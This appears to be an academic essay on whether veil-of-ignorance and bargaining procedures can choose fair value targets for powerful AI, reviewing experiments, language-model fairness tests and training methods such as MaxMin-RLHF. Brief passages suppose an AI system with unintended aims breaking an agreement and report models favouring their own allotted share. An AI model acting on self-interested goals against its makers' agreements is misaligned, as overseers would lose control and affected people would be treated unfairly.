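In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) calls Rawls's natural duty to comply with just institutions wishful thinking. He points out that nearly everyone who plays the prisoner's dilemma for money in a laboratory ends up defecting after about ten rounds. This is evidence against unconditional commitment, but weaker evidence against a sense of justice. Rawls's citizens comply partly because they know that everyone else does, and people who care about fairness may also stop cooperating when others take advantage of them.

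Such people may get little reassurance from an agreement about AI. Institutions in a large society can survive some dishonest citizens, but if only a few companies and governments can build the most powerful systems, a single defector may make the agreement fail, and the others know this.

Binmore thinks people cooperate because they deal with one another repeatedly. By the folk theorem of game theory, patient players who can observe each other's behaviour can sustain any agreement they all prefer to the state of nature, because anyone who cheats loses the benefits of later cooperation. *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) gives the example of the Antwerp diamond market, where traders hand over stones for inspection without written contracts. They seldom cheat, because the other traders exclude anyone they suspect.

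AI developers who expect to need one another's chips, staff or goodwill for years have a reason to keep the agreement, because breaking it could get them excluded from future dealings. But if a developer expects its next system to make it independent of everyone else, it would no longer fear exclusion, and the folk theorem would give it no reason to keep its word.

### An AI system as the enforcer

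The enforcer in Binmore's utilitarian case is a philosopher-king, an all-powerful and benevolent ruler who has no goods of his own and carries out the people's instructions. He represents an ideal government. Real officials have their own interests, and Binmore thinks the dispute between utilitarians and egalitarians is about when we can trust an enforcement agency not to become corrupt.

An AI system powerful enough to enforce its own value target would come closer to this ideal than any government, if it reliably did what its makers intended. If the system served R and Ana demanded another toss after the launch, it would keep serving R. Her willingness to comply would therefore matter less, and so would Binmore's argument for equal gains.

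This works only if the enforcer is independent of the parties. If Ana's company can retrain the system or switch it off, she still has a fallback after the launch, so the agreement has to suit her for as long as she keeps that control. A system with aims that nobody intended becomes another party with its own reasons to break the agreement.

Reliable enforcement would make more agreements possible. The lottery between R and Q is worth 35 to Ana before the draw, which is just enough for her to accept it, and the system could then hold her to R. But enforcement would also remove a protection for people like Cleo. When people can resist, an arrangement that leaves some of them badly off is hard to maintain, so the others have a practical reason to improve it. If a system can keep order whatever Cleo thinks of R, Ben no longer has to worry that her resentment will cause instability, though the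 moral objection to leaving her at 20 is as strong as before.

Consent to the launch matters more for the same reason. People who accept an unfair tax can campaign against it the following year, but they may never get another chance to change an unfair value target once a system enforces it. Before the launch, no system enforces the target, and anyone who can block the project has good reason to use that power while they have it. Suppose Ana's fallback is 35 before the launch and would drop to 10 afterwards because the new system would make her own obsolete. She would not agree to launch R, even though she would have no reason to leave it once it was running.

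### Whose support the launch needs

Kosoy limited her proposed bargain to people alive at the launch, partly because an AI system can reliably identify only people who exist, and partly because the launch needs no one else's support. She argued that if those people care about future generations, their preferences will already reflect that.

Another participant in the discussion worried about what would happen if the first bargain led to further ones that included new people. Suppose most people are willing to share their power with newcomers, but in each round the holders of a tenth of the shared power decide to keep it permanently. After 20 rounds, only about 12 per cent of the power would still be open to sharing. The participant later dropped the objection. Kosoy's bargain happens only once, and it should find any better procedure that everyone could accept.

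Kosoy's argument about support shows whose agreement the designers must obtain, but not whose interests should count. Taken literally, it would also exclude many people who are alive. If Ana and Ben can launch the system without Cleo, they don't need her support either. A fourth plan could give Ana and Ben 60 each and Cleo nothing. With fallbacks of 0, Nash's rule for the two of them picks this plan, because its product is 3,600, compared with 2,700 for R, 2,400 for Q and 1,600 for P. Behind a veil that includes Cleo, the plan loses under both rules, because R has a higher average and P has a higher minimum.

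It therefore seems better to use the veil to rank the plans, counting everyone whose interests matter, and to apply the participation constraint only afterwards. Comparing the two results then shows who loses from the concession and how much. With Ana's fallback at 35, a group that ranks plans by their average would have to move from R to Q, which gives Ana 50 more and Ben 60 less. Ben could at least see that he was giving up 60 to secure Ana's cooperation, and the three of them could look for a way to secure it with a smaller loss.

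### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

When people really don't know what position they will be in, even selfish people may have reason to agree to share. Binmore thinks human fairness began this way. He compares it to food sharing among vampire bats, which are likely to die if they go about sixty hours without feeding. A bat that has fed will often give blood to a hungry one that has helped it before, because it may be the hungry one next time. Binmore suggests that early humans who shared food were insuring themselves in the same way, without having to imagine being someone else.

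Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). While it is unclear which project will succeed first, each has a selfish reason to commit to sharing the benefits. For example, he suggested that a company could promise to distribute any profits above an extremely high level. The promise would cost the company little while such profits were unlikely, and would be worth a great deal to everyone else if the company ever made them.

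Suppose either Ana or Ben will lead in AI. The leader will get 90 and the other 10, unless they agree to share, in which case each will get 60. Sharing gives a higher total because it avoids a wasteful race. At even odds, competing is worth an average of 50 to each of them, so both prefer to share. Ana will prefer to compete once her chance of leading passes 62.5 per cent. At 70 per cent, competing is worth 66 to her, so she will refuse an equal split and hold out for at least 66.

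Ana therefore still judges any deal against her fallback, which is what she expects to get by competing. The better her chance of winning, the higher that fallback is. A veil would remove the influence of fallbacks, but real uncertainty only makes them more equal, and only while the odds are close. Confidence can also prevent a deal that would be good for both parties. If Ana and Ben each believe that they have a 70 per cent chance of leading, both will refuse to share, even though they cannot both be right.

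People who have no chance of leading get no protection from this kind of uncertainty. If Cleo will get 10 whoever wins, Ana and Ben can insure each other without including her, since neither of them could turn out to be Cleo. Most people and most governments are now in Cleo's position, because they can be fairly sure that they will not build the most powerful systems. The few companies that might build them still cannot be certain which will be ahead in several years, so they have a selfish reason to make commitments to one another, but a much weaker one to make them to everybody else.

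A leader may have another reason to share, because leading in AI does not guarantee control of it. If Ana would get 90 when her system worked as intended and nothing when it failed, a 30 per cent chance of failure would reduce the value of leading to 63. If Ben's system carried no such risk for her, she would expect only about 47 from competing, even with a 70 per cent chance of leading. She would again prefer to share and get a certain 60, provided that sharing gave them time to make the system safe.

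Whatever Ana's reason for promising, she will be tempted to break her promise once she is ahead. Bats keep sharing because today's lucky bat may be hungry tomorrow, but a company that gains a lasting lead may never need help again. The commitment therefore has to bind the company before a leader emerges, perhaps through a contract that courts will enforce or an outside body that controls the company. Developers could also build the sharing rule into the system, if the other parties can check that it is there and that the leader cannot remove it. If Ana broke such a promise, Ben could reproach her for breaking an agreement she had really made.

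## Running the procedure with people, language models and learned preferences

Real uncertainty about who will lead in AI protects only those who might lead, so protecting everyone else requires a simulated veil of ignorance. Researchers have asked volunteers to reason as if they did not know their own position, and have considered whether language models could stand in for the parties. Others have designed training objectives that maximise the average or minimum satisfaction of people's preferences.

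### Groups that had to agree

In *Choosing Justice* (1992), the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer describe experiments in which groups of five people, mostly students, chose a principle for distributing income. The groups could pick any of four:

- the highest minimum income
- the highest average income
- the highest average that leaves nobody below a floor
- the highest average that keeps the gap between richest and poorest within a limit

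A group that wanted a floor or a limit also had to name the amount. The participants studied the principles, discussed them and tried to agree unanimously. The experimenters then randomly assigned each person to an income class and paid them according to the group's principle. If a group could not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

Of roughly 80 groups in North America and Poland, more than three quarters chose to maximise the average subject to a floor, and hardly any chose to maximise the minimum. The majority's rule resembles what Rawls called restricted utility, but without his protections for liberties and opportunities. Unlike maximin, it can select plan S, which leaves Cleo with 39, over a plan that gives everyone 40.

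Rawls complained that restricted utility has no definite standard for setting the floor. These groups did agree on figures, but each group had five people dividing an experimenter's money, so their success is weak evidence that a whole society could do the same.

The experiment is also a weak test of maximin. Rawls thought maximin rational when the alternatives could lead to an outcome a person could not accept, but the worst result here was a small payment. The veil hid only people's income class, so they kept their moral views and attitudes to risk. The rules also encouraged agreement, because anyone who held out for another principle risked leaving the whole group with a random distribution. This random distribution was a disagreement point, but it favoured nobody because no one knew which class they would be in.

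### One life against several

Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, report seven experiments with 6,261 participants. One used a standard dilemma in which pushing a man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six, and said whether they would want the man pushed. A push would raise their chance of surviving from one in six to five in six. When they then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, just under 40 per cent found the push acceptable, compared with about a quarter of participants who had not done the exercise.

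The researchers found similar shifts in a medical dilemma, in a policy choice about self-driving cars, and in a real donation to either a more or a less effective charity. They also ran control conditions to check whether people were repeating their first answer or had become used to thinking about probabilities, and neither explained the effect.

Since the researchers set the equal chances, this was a small version of Harsanyi's veil, and it is not very surprising that it favoured saving the larger number. It is more interesting that the effect carried over to a judgment people made without a veil. Most participants still rejected the push. They may have thought the man has a right not to be used in this way, which an exercise about chances of survival doesn't account for.

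### An assistant in a harvesting game

Weidinger and colleagues ran five studies with 2,508 participants. In the playable version, a participant and three computer-controlled players harvested trees in separate fields, some dense and some sparse, with the help of an AI assistant. Participants chose one of two principles for the assistant, which could either work mainly in the dense fields, where it would add most to the group's total, or help the players with the worst fields. Some participants knew which field they had, and others had to choose before finding out.

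People behind the veil favoured the worst-placed players more often. Weidinger and colleagues then told participants how the assistant would affect them and let them choose again. Those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to stand by their choice, even when they had a selfish reason to change it.

This is direct and encouraging evidence on whether people stand by a choice made behind a veil once they know who they are. But participants gave up little by doing so, and none of them could leave and build their own assistant. Ana refused R because she had a fallback of 35, and the participants had no such fallback. Some may also have stood by their choice because they wanted to be consistent, which would help hold an agreement together without showing that it was fair.

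### Why the experiments seem to conflict

| Experiment | What people chose between | Effect on the worst-off person | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frohlich and Oppenheimer | Four principles for distributing income | Some principles raise the lowest income more than others | Most groups chose the highest average above a floor |
| Huang, Greene and Bazerman (footbridge) | Letting one person die or letting five die | Somebody dies either way | More support for saving five |
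| Weidinger and colleagues | Raising the total harvest or helping the worst placed | One principle gives the worst placed more help | More support for helping the worst placed |

The harvesting result seems to favor maximin, but the footbridge result doesn't favor the average over maximin. In the footbridge dilemma, the worst-off person dies whatever happens, so maximin ranks the options equally. If we break the tie as Rawls suggested, by comparing the second-worst positions, maximin also favors saving the five people. Rawls's principles might still forbid the push, but only because of the man's liberties.

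A single rule between the average and maximin could explain both results. Suppose the assistant can add 10 units of wood to the harvest of a player who has 10, or 20 units to the harvest of a player who has 80. The second option adds more to the total, but someone who values each harvest by its logarithm would choose the first, because it doubles one player's harvest while the second raises the other's by a quarter. The same person would save five people rather than one, because those who die are equally badly off whichever choice is made.

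The available options explain part of the remaining difference. Frohlich and Oppenheimer offered a compromise, and most groups took it. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, so a participant who wanted a decent minimum and then the highest total had to pick whichever came closer. If she thought the worst field was too poor, she would have chosen to help its owner, and the researchers could not have told her apart from someone who always put the worst off first.

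Manski describes a more basic doubt about the veil. Harsanyi and Rawls each asserted that society as a whole would agree on a way to combine people's preferences, but they disagreed about which one. Critics asked how anyone could know that all free and rational people would accept either. Manski quotes Arrow's reply to Rawls: "There cannot be any rule that is completely acceptable to all." Arrow thought that people remain partly mysterious to one another, and that their different experiences may keep them from ever having the same information.

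The experiments support this doubt. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups did agree, but under a rule that rewarded agreement, and mostly on a principle that neither Harsanyi nor Rawls had predicted. In the other studies, the veil changed how many people gave each answer, but people still disagreed. Manski thinks economists do not yet know enough about people's preferences for equity to identify the best policy. In the meantime, he suggests working out which policy would be best under several assumptions about those preferences. The designers of an AI system could do the same with the rules that people choose in experiments. If P were best under most of those rules, the designers could defend P without claiming that everyone would choose the same rule.

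### Whether a language model has a side to take

People cannot forget who they are when an experimenter asks them to. As Neuman points out, a wealthy person behind a veil still has a lifetime's experience of wealth. A language model has no income, family or nationality, so it might seem better suited to choosing behind a veil. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) suggests that algorithms operate behind a veil because they have no self to be concerned about, although it concedes that this is not self-evident.

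Neuman makes a more cautious proposal. Rawls tried to reach impartiality by removing identity, whereas a language model might approach it by combining text from people with a great many identities. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere", but lists four processes that could make a model's answers look impartial:

- The model treats identity as irrelevant and protects liberties and the worst off, much as Rawls's parties would.
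- It produces a compromise between the positions in its training text.
- It reproduces the outlook of dominant institutions, especially educated, English-speaking and professional ones.
- Developers have rewarded it, in later training, for talking about fairness and inclusion.

Only the first resembles reasoning behind Rawls's veil. The second would weight people by how much they write, whereas Harsanyi's average weights them equally. If text from people like Ana were ten times as common as text from people like Ben or Cleo, an average with those weights would be 40 for P, about 71 for Q and 34 for R. Ana would get her favourite plan because her group had published more. Neuman warns that training does not count votes, since repetition, document quality and later fine-tuning all affect the result. None of these factors gives Cleo the same weight as Ana.

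In the abstract of a 2026 draft, Neuman announces data comparing the judgments of people, base models (trained only to predict text) and fine-tuned models (trained further on how to respond). The body contains no sample sizes or results, and the draft's main contribution is a set of proposed tests. Researchers would ask a model to choose without assigning it an identity, then tell it that it is rich or poor, then tell it that it does not know its position. In further versions, they would give it an equal chance of being each person, or a chance of being in each group that matches the group's size.

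Applied to the three plans, these versions can distinguish between rules that a single question would confuse.

| What the model is told | Highest average | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances of being Ana, Ben or Cleo | R | P |
| 60 per cent chance of being Ana, 20 per cent for each of the others | Q | P |
| 60 per cent chance of being Cleo, 20 per cent for each of the others | P | P |
| No chances | No answer without further assumptions | P |

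A model that changed its answer from R to Q to P as the chances changed would behave like Harsanyi's observer. If it chose P every time, it might be applying maximin, or it might have learned to favour whichever option sounds kindest to the poor. To tell these apart, Neuman suggests replacing familiar groups with invented ones, such as the Orins, the Belans and the Taves, and giving each a population, an income and a state of health. Another test would use a society in which a historically dominant group is now the poorest. A model that applied maximin would help that group, while one that had memorised which groups deserve sympathy might not.

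Comparing base and fine-tuned models could show where the pattern comes from. If concern for the worst off appears only after fine-tuning, the developers' choices probably produced it. The base model also reflects somebody's selection of text, so Neuman does not treat it as neutral. Developers who try to correct that selection have to decide whether to weight voices by population, vulnerability or past exclusion, which is the kind of question the veil was meant to settle.

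A model that passed all these tests would be useful for checking an argument or finding an overlooked objection. Neuman does not think its recommendation could make a distribution legitimate. He also rejects replacing consultation with simulated people, because the people a policy affects have political standing as well as opinions. If designers asked a model to speak for Cleo, she should still be able to correct what it said.

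### Models that know their own share

A language model may stop being a neutral adviser once it has a stake in the outcome. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models which goods they would receive and asked whether the division was acceptable. Each scenario involved four people and ten items. In one, the model is a pirate who receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to it, out of treasure worth $236. That is more than an equal share of $59, but the pirate might still prefer another pirate's items.

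The researchers compared the answers of seven models with those of 150 people who had each judged ten such divisions, giving up to 1,500 comparisons per model. The models agreed with people in 55 to 67 per cent of comparisons. Larger models and models built for advanced reasoning did not reliably agree more often. Agreement was highest when the share was very small or very large, which was also when people agreed most with one another.

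The models were stricter than people about some standards of fairness. They were especially likely to approve of envy-free divisions, in which nobody would rather have someone else's items, and their approval fell sharply for divisions that met only weaker standards. They were also more selfish in one respect, essentially never accepting a swap that would make another pirate better off and themselves worse off, which people sometimes did.

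The models' own shares weren't hidden from them, so this did not test a veil. But it is evidence against the idea that having no self makes an algorithm impartial, because the models favoured a position that a few words in the prompt had given them. Developers increasingly use models as agents that act for a particular person or company, and such an agent has a side from the start. Neuman adds that an agent with lasting goals of its own might also become an interested party. A veil for such an agent would have to hide whether it would be a person or an AI system.

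In a version with a veil, the model would see all four bundles without knowing which one it would get. Agreement with people would then be a doubtful measure of success, since the people in the original study knew their shares. Han and colleagues fine-tuned two models on people's answers to bring them closer to human judgments, but the models mainly learned to give the most common answer to each question. A model trained this way would be a poor substitute for a varied group of parties, because it would hide the disagreement the procedure is meant to deal with.

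### Training on an average or a minimum

Developers could also leave the parties out and build the rule into the system's objective. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) describes an AI system that first learns a detailed model of the world, including the people in it. A simulated version of each person then explores every future the system might bring about and rates it from 0 to 1. The system acts to maximise the average rating.

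The simulated people have the values that people hold now, not the ones they would hold in the future they are rating. Otherwise the system could score well by changing people until they were easy to please. Hibbard also counts only people who exist when the system makes its decision, so that it cannot gain by creating people who are easily satisfied. He proposes updating the list of people and their values regularly, because he thinks it would be catastrophic for AI systems to keep serving outdated values.

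Hibbard admits there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's ratings. He defends the limits of 0 and 1 as a form of "one person, one vote". But the result still depends on how people use the scale within those limits. If Ana, Ben and Cleo divide their original figures by 100, R has the highest average, at 0.47. If each of them instead gives 1 to their favourite plan and 0 to their least favourite, Ana rates P at 0.2, Ben rates it at 0.17 and Cleo rates it at 1. P then has the highest average, at 0.46, and Q and R average 0.33 each.

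He also considered maximising the lowest rating, as a version of Rawls's view. One of the two technical problems he found is that an inconsolable person might rate every future at 0.01. When ratings are averaged, this person has no influence on the choice, because the same low rating counts against every option. But if the lowest rating decides, every option scores 0.01 and the system has no basis for choosing between them. Rawls's own theory avoids this problem, since an inconsolable person may have plenty of primary goods.

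The other problem is how to count people who die. If a person who is going to die counts as 0, the minimum is 0 whatever the system does for everyone else. If the system leaves the dead out of the calculation, it can raise the minimum by letting the least satisfied person die. Under R, for example, Cleo's death would raise the minimum from 20 to 30. Hibbard also thought it politically unrealistic to help only the least satisfied, because even the most progressive societies help other citizens too.

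He settled on a compromise between the two, an average that gives extra weight to improving low ratings, and compared it to progressive taxation. The design was theoretical, and he conceded that nobody could compute his equations exactly with the resources of this universe.

Later researchers used the maximin rule to train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally fits one reward model to everybody's judgments. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) instead sort the judgments into clusters with similar preferences, fit a reward model to each, and train the language model to improve its score for the cluster it serves worst. They reported that this raised the win rate for minority groups, meaning how often the model's answers won comparisons by those groups' standards, by over 33 per cent without making results worse for majority groups.

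Those tests used small models, GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B. The worst-served cluster may not contain the people who are worst off. It could include a rich user who dislikes a model's tone and exclude a poor user who likes it. The method distributes good answers, whereas Rawls was concerned with people's prospects in life.

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) reduces the computation needed to train on rules other than a weighted average, including rules that favour whichever objective does worst. The method also extends to several groups of people. This makes a compromise like Hibbard's easier to try, but developers still have to decide which compromise to use and whether their data can support it.

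### What comparisons leave out

Most preference data consist of comparisons. A rater sees two answers and picks one. To turn these choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers answer a to answer b is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

where r is the reward, a number that represents how good each answer is. If the rewards are equal, the chance is a half, and it approaches certainty as the gap grows.

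Suppose 60 per cent of people slightly prefer a, by 1 unit of utility, while 40 per cent strongly prefer b, by 10 units. The average change from choosing a over b is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

so b is better on average. But if everybody simply picks the answer they prefer, a wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. A single reward model fitted to these choices gives a the higher reward, by about 0.4. It would give the same result if the majority had the strong preference and the minority the weak one, because the choices would be identical.

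Even many choices from each person don't show how strongly that person cares, unless we make a further assumption about how reliably people choose. The model assigns a reward gap of about 2.2 to someone who picks option a nine times in ten, and about 4.6 to someone who picks it 99 times in 100. The second person may care twice as much, or may just pay more attention.

Maximin has a different problem with the same data. If we add 10 to every reward in Ana's model, the gaps between rewards stay the same, so the model predicts the same choices. We therefore can't tell from comparisons whether Ana is better or worse off than Cleo. A method that trains on the lowest score has to set the zero of each person's or cluster's scale in some other way, and that choice can determine who counts as worst served.

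Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this can lower average utility by comparing the highest average a model could achieve with what different training methods achieve in the worst case. Standard RLHF can fall far short of that maximum, and in some settings there is no limit to how far. A method that looks for the model whose answers do best in comparisons against their strongest alternative has the best possible worst-case guarantee. This guarantee weakens as people's choices respond more sharply to small differences in utility, because slight and strong preferences then produce nearly the same choices.

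Developers could instead ask Ben what chance of R, with Q otherwise, would be as good to him as P for certain. In the example he would answer one in six, which places P a sixth of the way from Q to R on his scale. Ana could answer the same question about a chance of Q, with R otherwise, and would place P a fifth of the way from R to Q on hers. These answers would measure the relative strength of each person's own preferences, but the developers would still have to decide how to compare Ben's scale with Ana's.

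People's own choices may also fail to show what they think is fair. Manski proves that a person will act as if she were purely self-centred if her action cannot affect the overall distribution and her concern for equality does not change how she ranks her own options. Ben may choose the assistant that serves him best and still want a policy under which it serves Cleo better. To learn about such views, Manski favours surveying a random sample of people about what they would choose in hypothetical situations. Asking people about a whole policy would be closer to what the parties decide behind a veil than asking them to rate single answers, though they might answer less carefully.

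### Approximating an agreement

A system that cannot calculate an average might try to work out what the people it affects would agree to. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues, including Gabriel, who proposed a veil for AI, suggest a way to do this without a full negotiation every time. The system would choose a method according to how unusual the case is and how much is at stake. It could follow an existing rule, consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, simulate a negotiation, or bring real people together.

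Researchers tested part of the idea on four language models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The main test had 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as deciding whether to open a protected file when its owner, a research collaborator, can't be reached. Following the usual rule was right in half the cases, while in the rest, breaking it would benefit everyone involved, including the person it normally protects. Each prompt told the model to decide without further guidance, to apply rules, to simulate a bargain, or to first choose between rules and bargaining.

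Applying rules took little computation but often failed in the hard cases. Simulated bargaining was almost always right but used the most computation. Models that chose their own method fell between the two in both accuracy and computation, and the smallest model, o4-mini, gained most from this guidance. But Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and decided the right answers using mutual benefit as the standard, so a prompt to look for mutual benefit could be expected to do well. The test shows that the models could follow the method with different amounts of computation, but it is weak evidence that real people would accept the answers.

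They suggest measuring how good an agreement is by the Nash product, which multiplies together each person's gain over a baseline without cooperation. The system picks the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the computing the method uses. Nash's own rule does not depend on the scale of each person's utilities, but with the penalty, the choice of method does. If we multiply Ana's figures by ten, the best plan stays the same, but a simulation that takes a lot of computing looks more worthwhile because its penalty has not changed. The system would therefore need a common scale for people's utilities and the penalty.

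A simulated bargain also protects people differently from a simulated veil. Suppose that opening the file would benefit each of two colleagues by 30 and harm its owner by 10. In a bargain, the owner would refuse unless the others made up the loss. Behind the veil, a chooser with an equal chance of being any of the three would open the file, because the average gain is 16.7. The bargain gives the better answer if the owner has a right to privacy, but the veil does if the owner is merely being difficult.

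Levine and colleagues mention a veil of ignorance as another method that a system might simulate, but they did not test one. They require agreements to be free from deception, manipulation and coercion, which rules out some threats but not a good fallback that comes from wealth or an early lead. A fallback of 25 for Ana would still shift Nash's solution to Q, but it would not change the choice behind a veil. More computing power would not make the two methods agree, so a system that used a veil as a shortcut to Nash's bargain would be approximating a different solution.
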